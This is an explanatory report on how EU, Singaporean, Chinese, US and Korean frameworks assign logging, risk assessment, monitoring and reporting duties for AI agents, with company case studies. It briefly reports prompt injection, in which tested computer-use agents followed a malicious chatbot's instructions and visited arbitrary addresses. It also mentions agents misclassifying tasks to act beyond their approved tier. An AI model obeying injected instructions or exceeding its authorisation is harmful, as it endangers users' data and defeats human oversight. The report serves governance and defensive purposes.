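# Logging, risk assessment, monitoring and incident duties for AI agents across their lifecycle

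## AI agents, their lifecycle and the frameworks that govern them

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to plan and take actions over several steps to reach a goal a user has set. While a chatbot can explain why an invoice is overdue, an agent can find the invoice in the accounts database, write to the supplier and make the payment. It takes each of these actions through a tool call, which is a request to other software. Organisations already use agents for coding assistance, customer service and office workflows.

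Between 2024 and 2026, legislators, ministries and cyber security agencies in Europe, Asia, Oceania and North America issued rules and advice relevant to AI agents. Four duties recur in these documents: assessing what could go wrong, recording what the agent does, monitoring it in use and reporting serious failures. Some of these duties are required by law, and others are only recommended.

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. It has no legal definition in the EU, according to the European Commission's guidance page for companies, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* The Commission finds broad agreement that an agent must take in information from its environment and act in response. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, regulates "AI systems" and "general-purpose AI models", and the Commission considers those two definitions enough to cover agents. China's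 government, by contrast, specifically defines agents as systems "capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", in the unofficial translation accompanying Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*.

### The components of an agent

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes an agent as having eight parts. A language model at the centre interprets the request and works out what to do. Instructions in ordinary language set the agent's role and the limits on its conduct. Memory holds information from earlier exchanges or outside sources.

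A simple chatbot can have all of that. An agent can also plan the steps a task needs and use tools to write to files, query databases, control devices or make payments. It also needs protocols, the standard formats in which agents communicate with tools and with each other. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent Protocol connects agents to each other.

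The last two components exist for safety. Controls limit the agent through access rights, guardrails that check its behaviour before, during or after an action, or a requirement that a person approve the action. Logging and monitoring capture actions, decisions and interactions across all the other components. IMDA added both to its list of core components only in version 1.5, which it published in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies. On this view, logging is part of an agent's design, and an organisation that buys or builds an agent should expect it to have a log.

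Each part can fail in its own way. An agent may plan badly because it misread what the user wanted. It may call a tool that does not exist, pick the wrong tool, or give the right tool the wrong input. A protocol may connect it to an untrusted server whose code extracts the user's data. Assessing only the model, or logging only the final answer, will miss most of these failures.

Many systems contain several agents. They may work in sequence, each passing its output to the next; a supervising agent may call specialised agents as tools; or agents may work at the same time and hand tasks to one another. These arrangements create a delegation chain, in which a person authorises an agent, which may authorise further agents.

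### Action-space and autonomy

Two agents with the same eight components can differ greatly in what they may do, and IMDA separates two properties that people often conflate when they call an agent "powerful". Action-space is the range of actions open to an agent. It depends on the agent's tools and its permissions on them, including whether it works only in a sandbox (an environment sealed off from other systems), in the organisation's own systems or also in outside services, and whether it can only read data or also change it. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides for itself how to reach the goal. It depends on the agent's instructions, which may prescribe every step or leave the plan to the agent, and on human supervision. A person may approve every action, only significant ones such as changing a database, or only critical ones such as deleting it, or may just watch and audit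 afterwards.

IMDA illustrates this with a software engineering agent. One version has high autonomy but a small action-space, since it can search and read any file to diagnose a fault but cannot write to files or access external systems. Another can browse the web and modify files, which gives it a large action-space, but its autonomy is low because a human must approve each step.

In IMDA's risk ratings, a wider scope of action increases the damage an error can do, while greater autonomy makes an error more likely. An organisation can therefore reduce an agent's scope or its autonomy without changing the other. The Chinese technology company Tencent, for example, gives its engineers a coding agent called CodeBuddy that can edit files, run system commands and call outside services. By default, it can read files freely but needs approval to modify them, and that approval must be renewed each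 session. These approvals limit CodeBuddy's autonomy while leaving its scope of action wide.

The action space of some agents is hard to list. A computer-use agent operates a computer and browser as a person would, by scrolling, clicking and typing, so it does not depend on a fixed set of tools that an assessor could review one by one.

The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, which appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 65*, mentions "varying levels of autonomy" but has no equivalent of action-space. It describes a system that infers how to generate outputs, including decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments. Making a payment or deleting a file would have to fall under that last phrase. But the European Commission says that elsewhere in the Act, tool use can be a decisive factor in whether a general-purpose model is labelled as having "systemic risk".

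### The lifecycle and the four duties

An agent's lifecycle runs from design and development through testing and deployment to operation and retirement, though issuers of guidance divide it differently. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies, gives separate advice on designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. The design advice is mainly for developers, while the advice on deployment and operation is mainly for vendors and operators. IMDA groups its technical controls into three stages: during development, before deployment, and during and after deployment.

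The four duties run through all the stages, though the work changes:

- Assessment settles at the design stage which tasks and permissions the agent should have, checks before deployment whether it keeps to them, resumes in operation whenever the model, the tools or the surroundings change, and at retirement identifies what still depends on the agent.
- Recording starts with a design decision about what to capture, explains failed tests step by step, leaves a trace of each live task (the linked log entries that show every step), and preserves evidence after the agent has gone.
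- Monitoring needs alert thresholds from the designers, accompanies a gradual release to a few users or low-risk systems, catches unauthorised actions and behavioural drift in operation, and confirms at retirement that the agent's credentials no longer work.
- Reporting requires designers to name who must tell whom, returns defects from testing to the developers, carries serious failures in operation to providers and, where the law demands it, to authorities, and still applies when harm comes to light after retirement.

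Retirement gets the least attention. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give it no separate section, and IMDA addresses it mainly by advising organisations to remove agent identities they no longer need.

The stages in the list can also overlap or repeat. The European Commission's *Article 9* says risk management must be a continuous process throughout the lifecycle of a high-risk AI system, which is one in the categories that carry the strictest duties under the EU's AI Act. IMDA likewise wants organisations to return to their original risk assessment when they find an anomaly in operation.

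### Why agents strain rules written for outputs

Rules for systems that only produce outputs can rely on the time between an output and any action based on it, when a person can review and correct the output. For example, a bank employee reads a credit model's score before anything happens to the applicant. An agent can eliminate that time by acting on its own conclusion.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agent processes can outpace human monitoring, so that hallucinations (plausible but false outputs) or malicious behaviour go unnoticed. Requiring human approval for every action is a poor remedy because, as IMDA points out, constant requests produce alert fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has worked well so far. Errors can also spread from one step to the next. IMDA gives the example of a supply chain agent that hallucinates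 an inventory figure, causing later steps to order far too much or too little stock.

Outside tools pose a different problem because much of what an agent does happens in software that its provider does not run. Tools may operate beyond the system's monitoring boundary, according to the six agencies, and they can also send instructions back to the model. Google and three Singapore government bodies, including IMDA, tested computer-use agents for public sector work. One of the tasks was safety testing other companies' chatbots. When a malicious chatbot put harmful instructions in its replies, the agent sometimes followed them and visited arbitrary web addresses.

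Agents may also create further agents. The six agencies note that operators cannot always see these sub-agents or the delegation chains behind them. They describe a hypothetical case in which planning, retrieval and execution agents jointly approve an incorrect payment. Because each agent handled only a small part of the task and the logs are fragmented, it is hard to tell which component or design choice caused the error.

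Finally, an agent may act differently on identical prompts. The six agencies attribute this to randomness in the model, differences in its context and changes in its environment. One successful test is therefore weak evidence of safety, and IMDA advises organisations to run tests many times and on varied data. After a failure, the agent may not repeat it when investigators give it the same prompt, so they will depend on the log more than investigators of conventional software usually do.

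How new these problems are is debatable. IMDA calls the underlying risks familiar, because agents are software built on language models and inherit the weaknesses of both. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to manage agents within existing cyber security frameworks. The European Commission, which describes its thinking on agents as preliminary, sees no gap in the AI Act's definitions. These positions are compatible with the difficulties above, because a legal definition can cover an agent even if the resulting duty, such as effective human oversight, is hard to carry out at machine speed.

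The issuers disagree more sharply about how far to use agents in the meantime. The six agencies recommend them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. IMDA is more permissive and matches the safeguards to the risk. China's government wants agents used across manufacturing, healthcare, finance and public administration, an approach which Geopolitechs summarizes as "deploy first, govern along the way".

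### Binding law, technical standards and voluntary guidance

Record-keeping can be required by law, specified in a technical standard or recommended in voluntary guidance. The AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk AI systems, and a provider that does not comply risks a penalty. The EU's standards bodies are writing a technical standard on how to meet that requirement, and a provider that does not follow the standard will have to prove in some other way that it meets the Act. IMDA advises organisations to log what their agents do. An organisation that disregards this advice breaks no rule, although other laws, such as those on data protection, may still apply to it.

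These are harmonised standards, which the Commission requests from the European standardisation organisations. Once the EU's Official Journal publishes the reference to a standard, authorities must presume that a system which meets the standard also meets the corresponding legal requirements. This presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. It applies only to the extent that the standard covers the requirement, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*. The Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, which include risk management, record-keeping and quality management, but incident reporting is not a separate area. The quality management area includes post-market monitoring, the provider's continuing analysis of how a released system performs.

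These standards are late, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the delay in its preamble as one reason why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. The regulation, which amended the AI Act and postponed the high-risk duties among other changes, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Companies cannot simply substitute an existing international standard. The European Commission considers that the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, do not match those of the quality management system the Act requires. The Commission's codes of practice, such as the one on general-purpose models, are also voluntary aids to compliance, but they do not give a presumption of conformity.

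China's Implementation Opinions on agents, which three government bodies issued on 8 May 2026, support mandatory standards in sectors such as healthcare, transport and public security. They direct regulators to arrange filing, testing and product recalls for agents in sensitive sectors, and leave lower-risk uses largely to self-assessment, platform rules and industry self-regulation. The Opinions are a policy document, so a company's specific obligations will come from the laws, regulations and standards that put them into effect.

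Guidance has no comparable enforcement mechanism. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026) presents IMDA's framework, which Singapore's digital ministry launched at Davos on 22 January 2026, as guidance for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. The six cyber security agencies state that their material is general and no substitute for professional advice. Contracts can still make guidance binding. IMDA tells deployers to agree security arrangements and performance guarantees with their suppliers in writing, and a supplier that signs such terms is bound by them.

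In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, but it places no duties on companies. Binding rules come from the states. California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three apply to frontier developers, the companies that develop the most capable models, so they usually won't cover an agent's deployer.

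As a result, the documents that cover agents in detail do not bind companies directly, and the laws that do have no separate category for agents.

| Framework | Issuer | Date | Addressees | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | European Parliament and Council | In force 1 August 2024; amended July 2026 | Providers and deployers of AI systems; providers of general-purpose models | Binding law, with staggered application dates |
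| Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | Infocomm Media Development Authority, Singapore | 22 January 2026; version 1.5 on 20 May, updated 5 June | Organisations that deploy agents, their own or a supplier's | Voluntary guidance |
| Implementation Opinions on agents | Cyberspace Administration, National Development and Reform Commission, and Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, China | 8 May 2026 | Regulators, developers, platforms and industry bodies | Government policy, for later rules and standards to carry out |
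| Careful adoption of agentic AI services | Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US (two) | May 2026 | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Voluntary guidance |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | NIST, United States | February 2026 | Standards bodies and the agent industry | Standards work; no duty on companies |
| Senate Bill 53 | State of California | In force since January 2026 | Frontier developers | Binding state law |
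| RAISE Act | State of New York | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Binding state law |
| Senate Bill 315 | State of Illinois | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Binding state law |

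## Which agents and which companies the duties bind

The binding laws have no category for agents, so a company has to use more general criteria to work out whether they cover its agent. In the EU, coverage depends mainly on the provider's intended use for the system. In China it depends on the sector and the likely impact, and under the US frontier laws on the size of the model and of its developer. An agent that ranks job applicants can therefore be subject to heavy duties in one place and none in another.

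### The EU test, step by step

A provider that supplies an agent in the EU must determine whether the agent is an AI system, whether its intended purpose makes it high-risk, and whether an exemption applies. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), providers make this assessment themselves, under the supervision of market surveillance authorities. The Commission released the draft for comment in May 2026. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can authoritatively interpret the AI Act.

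Agents built on language models readily meet the definition of an AI system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with each part of the definition and finds that they satisfy all of it. "Varying levels of autonomy" covers both an agent that needs approval for every action and one that needs none. "Adaptiveness" covers an agent that builds up a memory or adjusts to feedback. Agents that only follow fixed rules need closer examination because the definition requires a system to infer how to generate its outputs. The Commission warns that some automated decision-making software falls outside the definition.

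The next step is to identify the agent's intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. Under Article 6 of the Act, an agent can then fall into the high-risk category in two ways, through regulated products or through a list of sensitive uses.

Under the product route, an agent is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), narrowed this route by excluding systems used only for the non-safety aspects of tasks such as user assistance, automation or service efficiency. A system whose failure would endanger health or safety still counts. An agent that only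 advises a building manager on a lift's electricity use would probably fall outside the route, but one that controls the lift's emergency brake would still be covered.

The amendments also moved machinery to a different part of Annex I. The Commission must now write the corresponding AI requirements into the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

For most office agents the relevant route is Annex III, the list of sensitive uses. Nannini and colleagues sorted common agents by what they do and which laws this triggers, with these results for four of them:

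| Agent | Typical actions | High-risk under Annex III? |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Screens CVs, ranks candidates, schedules interviews, drafts rejections | Yes |
| Finance and accounting | Checks invoices, triggers payments, reconciles accounts | Only if it assesses creditworthiness |
| Customer service | Answers queries, changes orders, processes refunds | Only if it forms part of credit or insurance decisions |
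| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys code | Not for these actions, though other EU rules may apply |

The range of actions an agent can take has little bearing on these results. An accounting agent that can pay large invoices without approval may fall outside the high-risk rules, while a recruitment agent that can only read CVs and return a ranked list is covered by them. This follows from the Act's purpose, which is to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company that wants to protect its own money will need other guidance.

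### The exemption and its limits

An Annex III system is exempt from high-risk classification under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for someone else's assessment. An agent that converts CVs to a common format might qualify. The privacy software company Secure Privacy notes in its summary of the draft guidelines that the exemption is never available to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal characteristics, so an agent that scores applicants for suitability is very unlikely to qualify.

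A provider that claims the exemption must document its assessment before release and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can ask to see the assessment. The European Parliament and Council shortened the registration form in 2026 but kept both duties.

Under the draft guidelines, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, a high-risk agent remains high-risk even if a person approves its decisions, because human involvement does not change the system's purpose. The Act requires human oversight once a system is high-risk. The recruitment software company X0PA, whose agents IMDA describes, leaves shortlisting and final selection to human recruiters. This may well make the agents safer, but they would still fall under Annex III if X0PA supplied them in the EU.

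The draft treats AI systems that form part of a more complex system as one system for classification, and the law firm Slaughter and May notes that this covers agentic set-ups. If one agent extracts employment histories, another compares them with the job description and a third writes the shortlist, the provider has to classify all three together. Otherwise a provider could divide a hiring system into parts that each looked like a narrow procedural task.

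### Why a general-purpose agent is hard to place

Suppose a provider sells an agent for "all your office work". One customer uses it to book meetings and summarise contracts. Another gives it 300 job applications and asks for the best ten. Only the second use appears in Annex III, although the software, tools and permissions are identical. The provider has to classify the product before it knows how customers will use it.

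Under the Commission's draft, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes those uses. This applies particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it. To stay out of the high-risk category, a provider would have to exclude hiring, for example, in its contracts, sales materials and technical documentation, and could not show the agent shortlisting candidates in a demonstration.

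One can reasonably object that the draft uses foreseeability to help decide what a provider intended. The Act distinguishes intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by definition lies outside the intended purpose, and the draft itself repeats that distinction. A broad reading of the draft could make almost every capable office assistant high-risk, even for customers who never use it to hire anyone, but a narrow reading would let providers sell hiring tools under a vaguer name. The Court of Justice may eventually have to decide between these readings.

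In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a short summary of the paper he co-wrote under the same title, Smith advises companies that sell general-purpose agents to choose now between two approaches. They can restrict high-risk uses by both contract and technical means, or design for the most demanding misuse they can foresee. Technical restrictions could include refusing to connect the agent to recruitment databases, but these restrictions will be less reliable for a computer-use agent, which can open the same databases in a browser.

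Neither strategy fully covers cases where an agent chooses a use itself. For example, a manager might ask an agent to "sort out the vacancy in accounts", and the agent might decide to rank the applicants. Nobody specified that use in advance, and it is unclear whether the manager has misused the product or given it a new purpose. The distinction matters because a company that gives an agent a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties, as explained below.

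### When the EU duties apply

Under the amending law, high-risk agents must meet the additional requirements from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The European Commission's service desk gives the same two dates. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, so guides that still give August 2026 as the deadline for high-risk systems are out of date.

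The Act's general date of application is still August 2026. Since then, transparency rules have applied to agents that interact with people or generate content, whether or not they are high-risk. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the same dates and reports that one of the delayed harmonised standards, on quality management, came out that month, while the others were still in development.

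The Act will apply to a high-risk agent released before the relevant date only if the agent's design changes significantly on or after that date. The Act's preamble equates such a change with a substantial modification, which is broadly an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Providers of agents often replace models and add tools, so this exemption may not last long. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they don't change.

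The amending law mentions agents once, listing "agentic AI" under emerging technologies in the codes for bodies that carry out conformity assessments. An assessment body can therefore apply for authority to examine such systems, but the code does not affect whether an agent is high-risk.

### China's tiers and classes of decision

China's Implementation Opinions (as translated by Geopolitechs) sort agents by where people use them and how much effect they could have. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the cyberspace authorities and the relevant sector regulators are to decide which uses to permit and to arrange filing (registration with the authorities), testing and recalls. The Opinions leave lower-risk fields, such as daily entertainment and office work, largely to self-regulation.

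China's provision on tiers does not define a sensitive sector, so a recruitment agent is difficult to classify there. The agent does ordinary office work, but its errors can deprive people of jobs. The EU's Annex III resolves the question by naming recruitment, whereas a company in China would have to wait for a regulator to decide.

The Opinions also divide the decisions that arise while an agent is working into three classes:

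- decisions that only the user may make
- decisions that the agent may make once the user has authorised them
- decisions that the agent may make autonomously.

Users are to keep the right to know what the agent does autonomously and the final say over it, and the agent must stay within the user's authorisation. The three classes suit agents better than the EU's classification in one respect, because a single agent may handle trivial and serious decisions within the same task. For example, it could search for a supplier autonomously, ask before placing an order and leave the user to sign a long contract. But the Opinions do not specify which actions fall into each class. Geopolitechs lists payments, file deletion, emails to customers and loan approvals among the actions that raise practical questions as a result.

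The translated text of the Opinions gives limited support for the view that companies already face enforceable duties. Much of it directs the state to accelerate research on policies and ethical standards, develop security tools and explore registration platforms. Even the filing provision is addressed to regulators, who are to act "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards". Summaries often give the impression that companies are already bound. For example, Geopolitechs' own commentary states that sensitive sectors "will face filing requirements", which a hurried reader could take as a present obligation.

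The provision on decisions comes closest to a duty for companies, because somebody must ensure that agents do not exceed their authorisation. But it does not specify who, and it sets no deadline or penalty. The claim is therefore wrong about the Opinions, though it may prove right about the rules that follow. Companies in China also remain subject to existing laws, such as those on generative AI and personal data. A developer in healthcare or finance would be sensible to prepare for filing and testing now, because the Opinions show what its regulator has been asked to build.

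### US state laws and South Korea

The American frontier laws apply regardless of what an agent is used for, whether screening job applicants or booking meetings. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning by the developer. The law's heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

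New York's RAISE Act uses the same $500 million revenue figure, and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 is a similar law. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure.

These thresholds exclude nearly every company that builds or uses agents. A start-up whose recruitment agent calls another company's model is excluded because it has not trained a frontier model, regardless of how many applicants the agent rejects. A bank with billions in revenue is also excluded if it only buys access to the model. The laws can still affect both companies indirectly, because their supplier may have to assess and disclose the model's risks.

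Colorado took an approach closer to the EU's. Its 2024 AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, covered systems that play a substantial part in "consequential decisions" on matters such as employment, lending and housing. It placed duties on developers and on deployers, such as an employer using a recruitment agent. In 2025 the legislature postponed the Act's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, and in 2026 policymakers turned to replacing it with narrower rules on automated decision-making. The 2024 text is therefore not a reliable guide to companies' current duties in Colorado.

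South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026, almost two years before the EU's main high-risk duties. It defines "high-impact" AI as systems that could significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in listed fields, which include healthcare, energy, transport, hiring and loan screening. A company must check in advance whether its system is high-impact and can ask the government to confirm the result. If it is, the company has to:

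- inform users beforehand
- operate a risk management plan
- explain the system's results as far as is technically feasible
- protect users and provide human supervision
- keep documents showing what it did.

The duties already exist, but the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines, so there has been little enforcement yet. As in the EU, the field of use determines whether an agent qualifies, and a recruitment agent probably would.

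### Providers and deployers under the EU Act

In the EU, most duties for a high-risk agent fall on its provider, the company that supplies it under its own name. The deployer, which uses the agent in its own operations, has fewer. A company that builds a recruitment agent for its own personnel department is both provider and deployer.

Nannini and colleagues explain that when a company builds an agent on another company's general-purpose model, the Act regulates the model and the agent separately. The model developer is responsible for the model under one chapter, and the agent's provider is responsible for the agent under another. Building on a compliant model does not make the agent compliant, because the model developer may know nothing about the agent's tools or the people it affects.

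The choice of model can also determine who supervises the agent. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office has exclusive authority over systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, developed the underlying model. Exceptions apply, particularly in sectors with their own supervisors. A start-up that builds on someone else's model generally answers to a national authority, as does an unrelated company that deploys an agent, whoever developed its model.

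### How a deployer becomes a provider

Deployers cannot assume that they will keep the lighter role. Under Article 25, a deployer, importer, distributor or other third party takes on the provider's duties in any of these cases:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
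- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The last case, a change of purpose, is the easiest to trigger with an agent. Changing the purpose of conventional software often requires new code, but a personnel manager may only need to give an agent new instructions and connect it to the applicant database. The employer could then have all of a provider's duties under the Act, such as risk management and technical documentation, for a product whose inner workings it has never seen.

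The amending law addresses part of this problem. The original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must cooperate closely with the new provider. Where relevant, it must provide sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing and validation.

The original provider, however, owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. Sellers of general-purpose agents therefore have a strong reason to exclude hiring from the permitted uses, because doing so helps to keep their product out of the high-risk category and relieves them of the duty to assist a customer who disregards the exclusion. It seems fair that a provider should not have to support a use it has prohibited, but the customer then has the provider's duties and little of the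 information it needs to fulfil them. Employers should therefore read the exclusions in an agent's terms before connecting it to applicants' data.

### Written agreements with suppliers

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process used in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers that offer tools or components to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models.

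The 2026 amendments made breaches of the duties on cooperation and written agreements subject to fines. The Act caps these fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

This duty was easier to design for software with a stable list of components. A recruitment agent might use one company's model, another's calendar and a third's background-check service, and its provider can sign agreements with all three. If the agent can also find and call new tools while working, the provider cannot sign agreements with every supplier in advance. The most practical answer is probably to limit the agent to an approved list of tools. That makes the agent less flexible but gives the provider a known set of suppliers to ask for help after a failure.

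### Singapore's supply chain

IMDA's framework divides the supply chain more finely than the EU Act does. Version 1.5 separated platform providers from the companies that build agents on their platforms. The table matches each of the framework's roles to its likely position under the EU Act, using a high-risk recruitment agent as an example.

| Role in Singapore's framework | Part in a recruitment agent | Likely position under the EU Act |
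|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Supplies the language model | Provider of a general-purpose model, and a supplier that needs a written agreement |
| Platform provider | Supplies the software on which others build agents | Supplier that needs a written agreement |
| System provider or app developer | Builds the agent and sells it under its own name | Provider of the high-risk system |
| Tool provider | Supplies the calendar or applicant database | Supplier that needs a written agreement, unless the open-source exemption applies |
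| Deployer | Uses the agent to fill its vacancies | Deployer, or provider in the cases listed in Article 25 |
| End user | Works with the agent as a recruiter | No separate role when acting for the employer |

One organisation may hold several of these roles. IMDA's approach differs from the EU's mainly in which role carries the most responsibility. IMDA addresses its advice to deployers and considers them accountable for what their agents do, even when other companies built every part. The EU Act requires more of the provider than of the deployer, and the provider can usually change the product.

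IMDA observes that deployers can find it hard to know what information a supplier's agent relies on, what it infers from conversations and how it stores data. It advises them to ask suppliers for disclosures about capabilities and data handling, and for technical features such as a separate identity token for each agent and logs of tool calls. If a supplier cannot offer these, the deployer should consider an alternative, build its own agent or limit what the agent may do, for instance by denying it sensitive data. Large suppliers may refuse to negotiate with a small company, and limiting the agent may then be its only realistic option.

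### How MSD confines vendors' agents

The drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, reduced this dependence by limiting where its suppliers' agents can act. Like many large companies, it uses several online software services that now include their own agents. By default, MSD restricts each agent to its vendor's platform. An agent in a personnel system, for example, could work with records there but could not change files in the company's research software.

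MSD reasons that each vendor has tested its agent within its own platform, but nobody may have thoroughly tested what happens when the agent acts across several. The standards for connecting such systems are also immature. Confining an agent to its vendor's platform limits how far an error can spread and preserves the benefits of the uses MSD has approved.

MSD also applies stricter checks as agents gain autonomy. It distinguishes five levels of agency, based on factors such as permissions, human oversight and access to data. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle undergo an established AI impact assessment, and those at the higher levels require a review of how they fit into the company's wider systems, with testing where appropriate. MSD considers monitoring alone inadequate for the highest levels. It is building a control layer that enforces its policies while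 agents are running, and will not enable higher autonomy until that layer is in place.

IMDA's account of the case includes no figures on errors prevented or work lost, so it is stronger evidence that a large company finds confinement practicable than that confinement works. Confinement also makes agents less useful, since much of their appeal lies in tasks that cross from one system to another. A confined agent can still do harm inside its own platform. A vendor's agent that never leaves a recruitment system can still reject the wrong applicants, and it would still be high-risk in the EU.

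## Assessing risk before an agent is deployed

Before an organisation releases an agent, it has to decide whether the agent is safe enough to use. Procedures for doing this differ in detail but share five steps. The organisation identifies the harms the agent could cause, estimates the likelihood and impact of each, limits what the agent can do, tests it, and then decides whether the residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards) is acceptable. If it isn't, the organisation has to tighten the limits and test again, or drop the project.

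Some projects should not be started. IMDA notes that software with fixed rules suits some tasks better than an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies suggest that organisations also consider eliminating low-value repetitive work instead of automating it.

### Singapore's factors for impact and likelihood

IMDA treats risk as a function of impact, the severity of a harm, and likelihood, the probability that it occurs. Its framework lists five factors for each, with these examples:

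| Affects | Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Domain and use | Summarises internal meetings | Executes financial transactions |
| Impact | Sensitive data | Sees only public information | Needs customers' personal data |
| Impact | External systems | Uses internal or sandboxed tools | Sends data to other companies' services |
| Impact | Scope of actions | Reads a database, or has a few set tools | Writes to the database, or can operate any program on a computer |
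| Impact | Reversibility | Schedules meetings | Emails people outside the organisation |
| Likelihood | Autonomy | Follows a set procedure | Chooses every step itself |
| Likelihood | Task complexity | Extracts action points from a transcript | Applies a nuanced data-sharing policy to outside requests |
| Likelihood | Exposure to external systems | Reads a knowledge base that trusted staff maintain | Reads the open web |
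| Likelihood | Outside operator | Built and maintained in-house | Supplied by a vendor that discloses little |
| Likelihood | System complexity | One agent working through a sequence | Several agents that decide together and hand over tasks |

Access to external systems creates two risks because data can travel in both directions. An agent that sends data to another company's service may leak it, and an agent that reads web pages may pick up an attacker's instructions. Sensitive data poses a greater risk if the agent has a persistent memory, which can carry the data from one session into another. Whether an action is reversible also depends on its legal effects. For example, a company that deletes a mistaken order from its own database may still owe the supplier money.

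Complex tasks are riskier partly because they have more steps, and each step is another chance for error. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete a five-step task without error about 95% of the time but a 50-step task only about 61% of the time. In practice, errors are rarely independent, since a later step may build on an earlier mistake or correct it.

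IMDA does not weight the factors or set a score at which an organisation should stop. This suits organisations of very different sizes, but it means two assessors could reach different conclusions about the same agent.

### How Dayos sorted its IT tickets

Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, used this kind of analysis to write working rules. It replaced its ServiceNow ticketing software with an agent built on its own platform, Hero, which now handles every internal IT request. According to IMDA, the change took 45 days and cut licence costs by $121,000 a year.

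Before the launch, Dayos scored every type of ticket against three questions:

- How bad is it if the agent gets this wrong?
- Can someone undo the action?
- Is it realistic for a person to review each step?

The scores placed each type of ticket in a tier, and the tier determined how much the agent could do alone.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Severity and reversibility | Typical tickets | What the agent may do |
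|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Low severity, fully reversible | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Proposes a solution and adjusts it until the user confirms; no engineer takes part |
| 2 | 30% | Moderate severity, partly reversible | Updates to the chart of accounts, corrections to data mappings, failed connections between systems | Checks logs, identifies the probable cause and proposes a fix; an engineer must approve it before anything runs |
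| 3 | 10% | High severity, limited reversibility | Releases of live software, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

A reviewer also audits a sample of tier 1 actions biweekly. Each action's record shows how the agent classified the ticket and how confident it was. Dayos says it will reconsider some tier 3 tasks once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have proven effective in live use.

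The main strength of this method is that it assesses each action separately, so an agent can be allowed to manage passwords freely but not security settings. The six agencies likewise advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Dayos's questions omit likelihood, which is understandable for an agent with no track record, but it means the tiers don't distinguish frequent errors from rare ones.

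Sorting tickets into tiers is a weak point because, although people defined the tiers, the agent judges each ticket's urgency and complexity. It could treat a request for access to the payroll folder as a routine tier 1 access request or a tier 3 change to permissions. The agencies want designers or operators to decide when an action needs human approval, and they warn against delegating that decision to the agent. A dependable safeguard would be to withhold the credentials that tier 3 actions require, so that such an action fails if the agent misclassifies the ticket.

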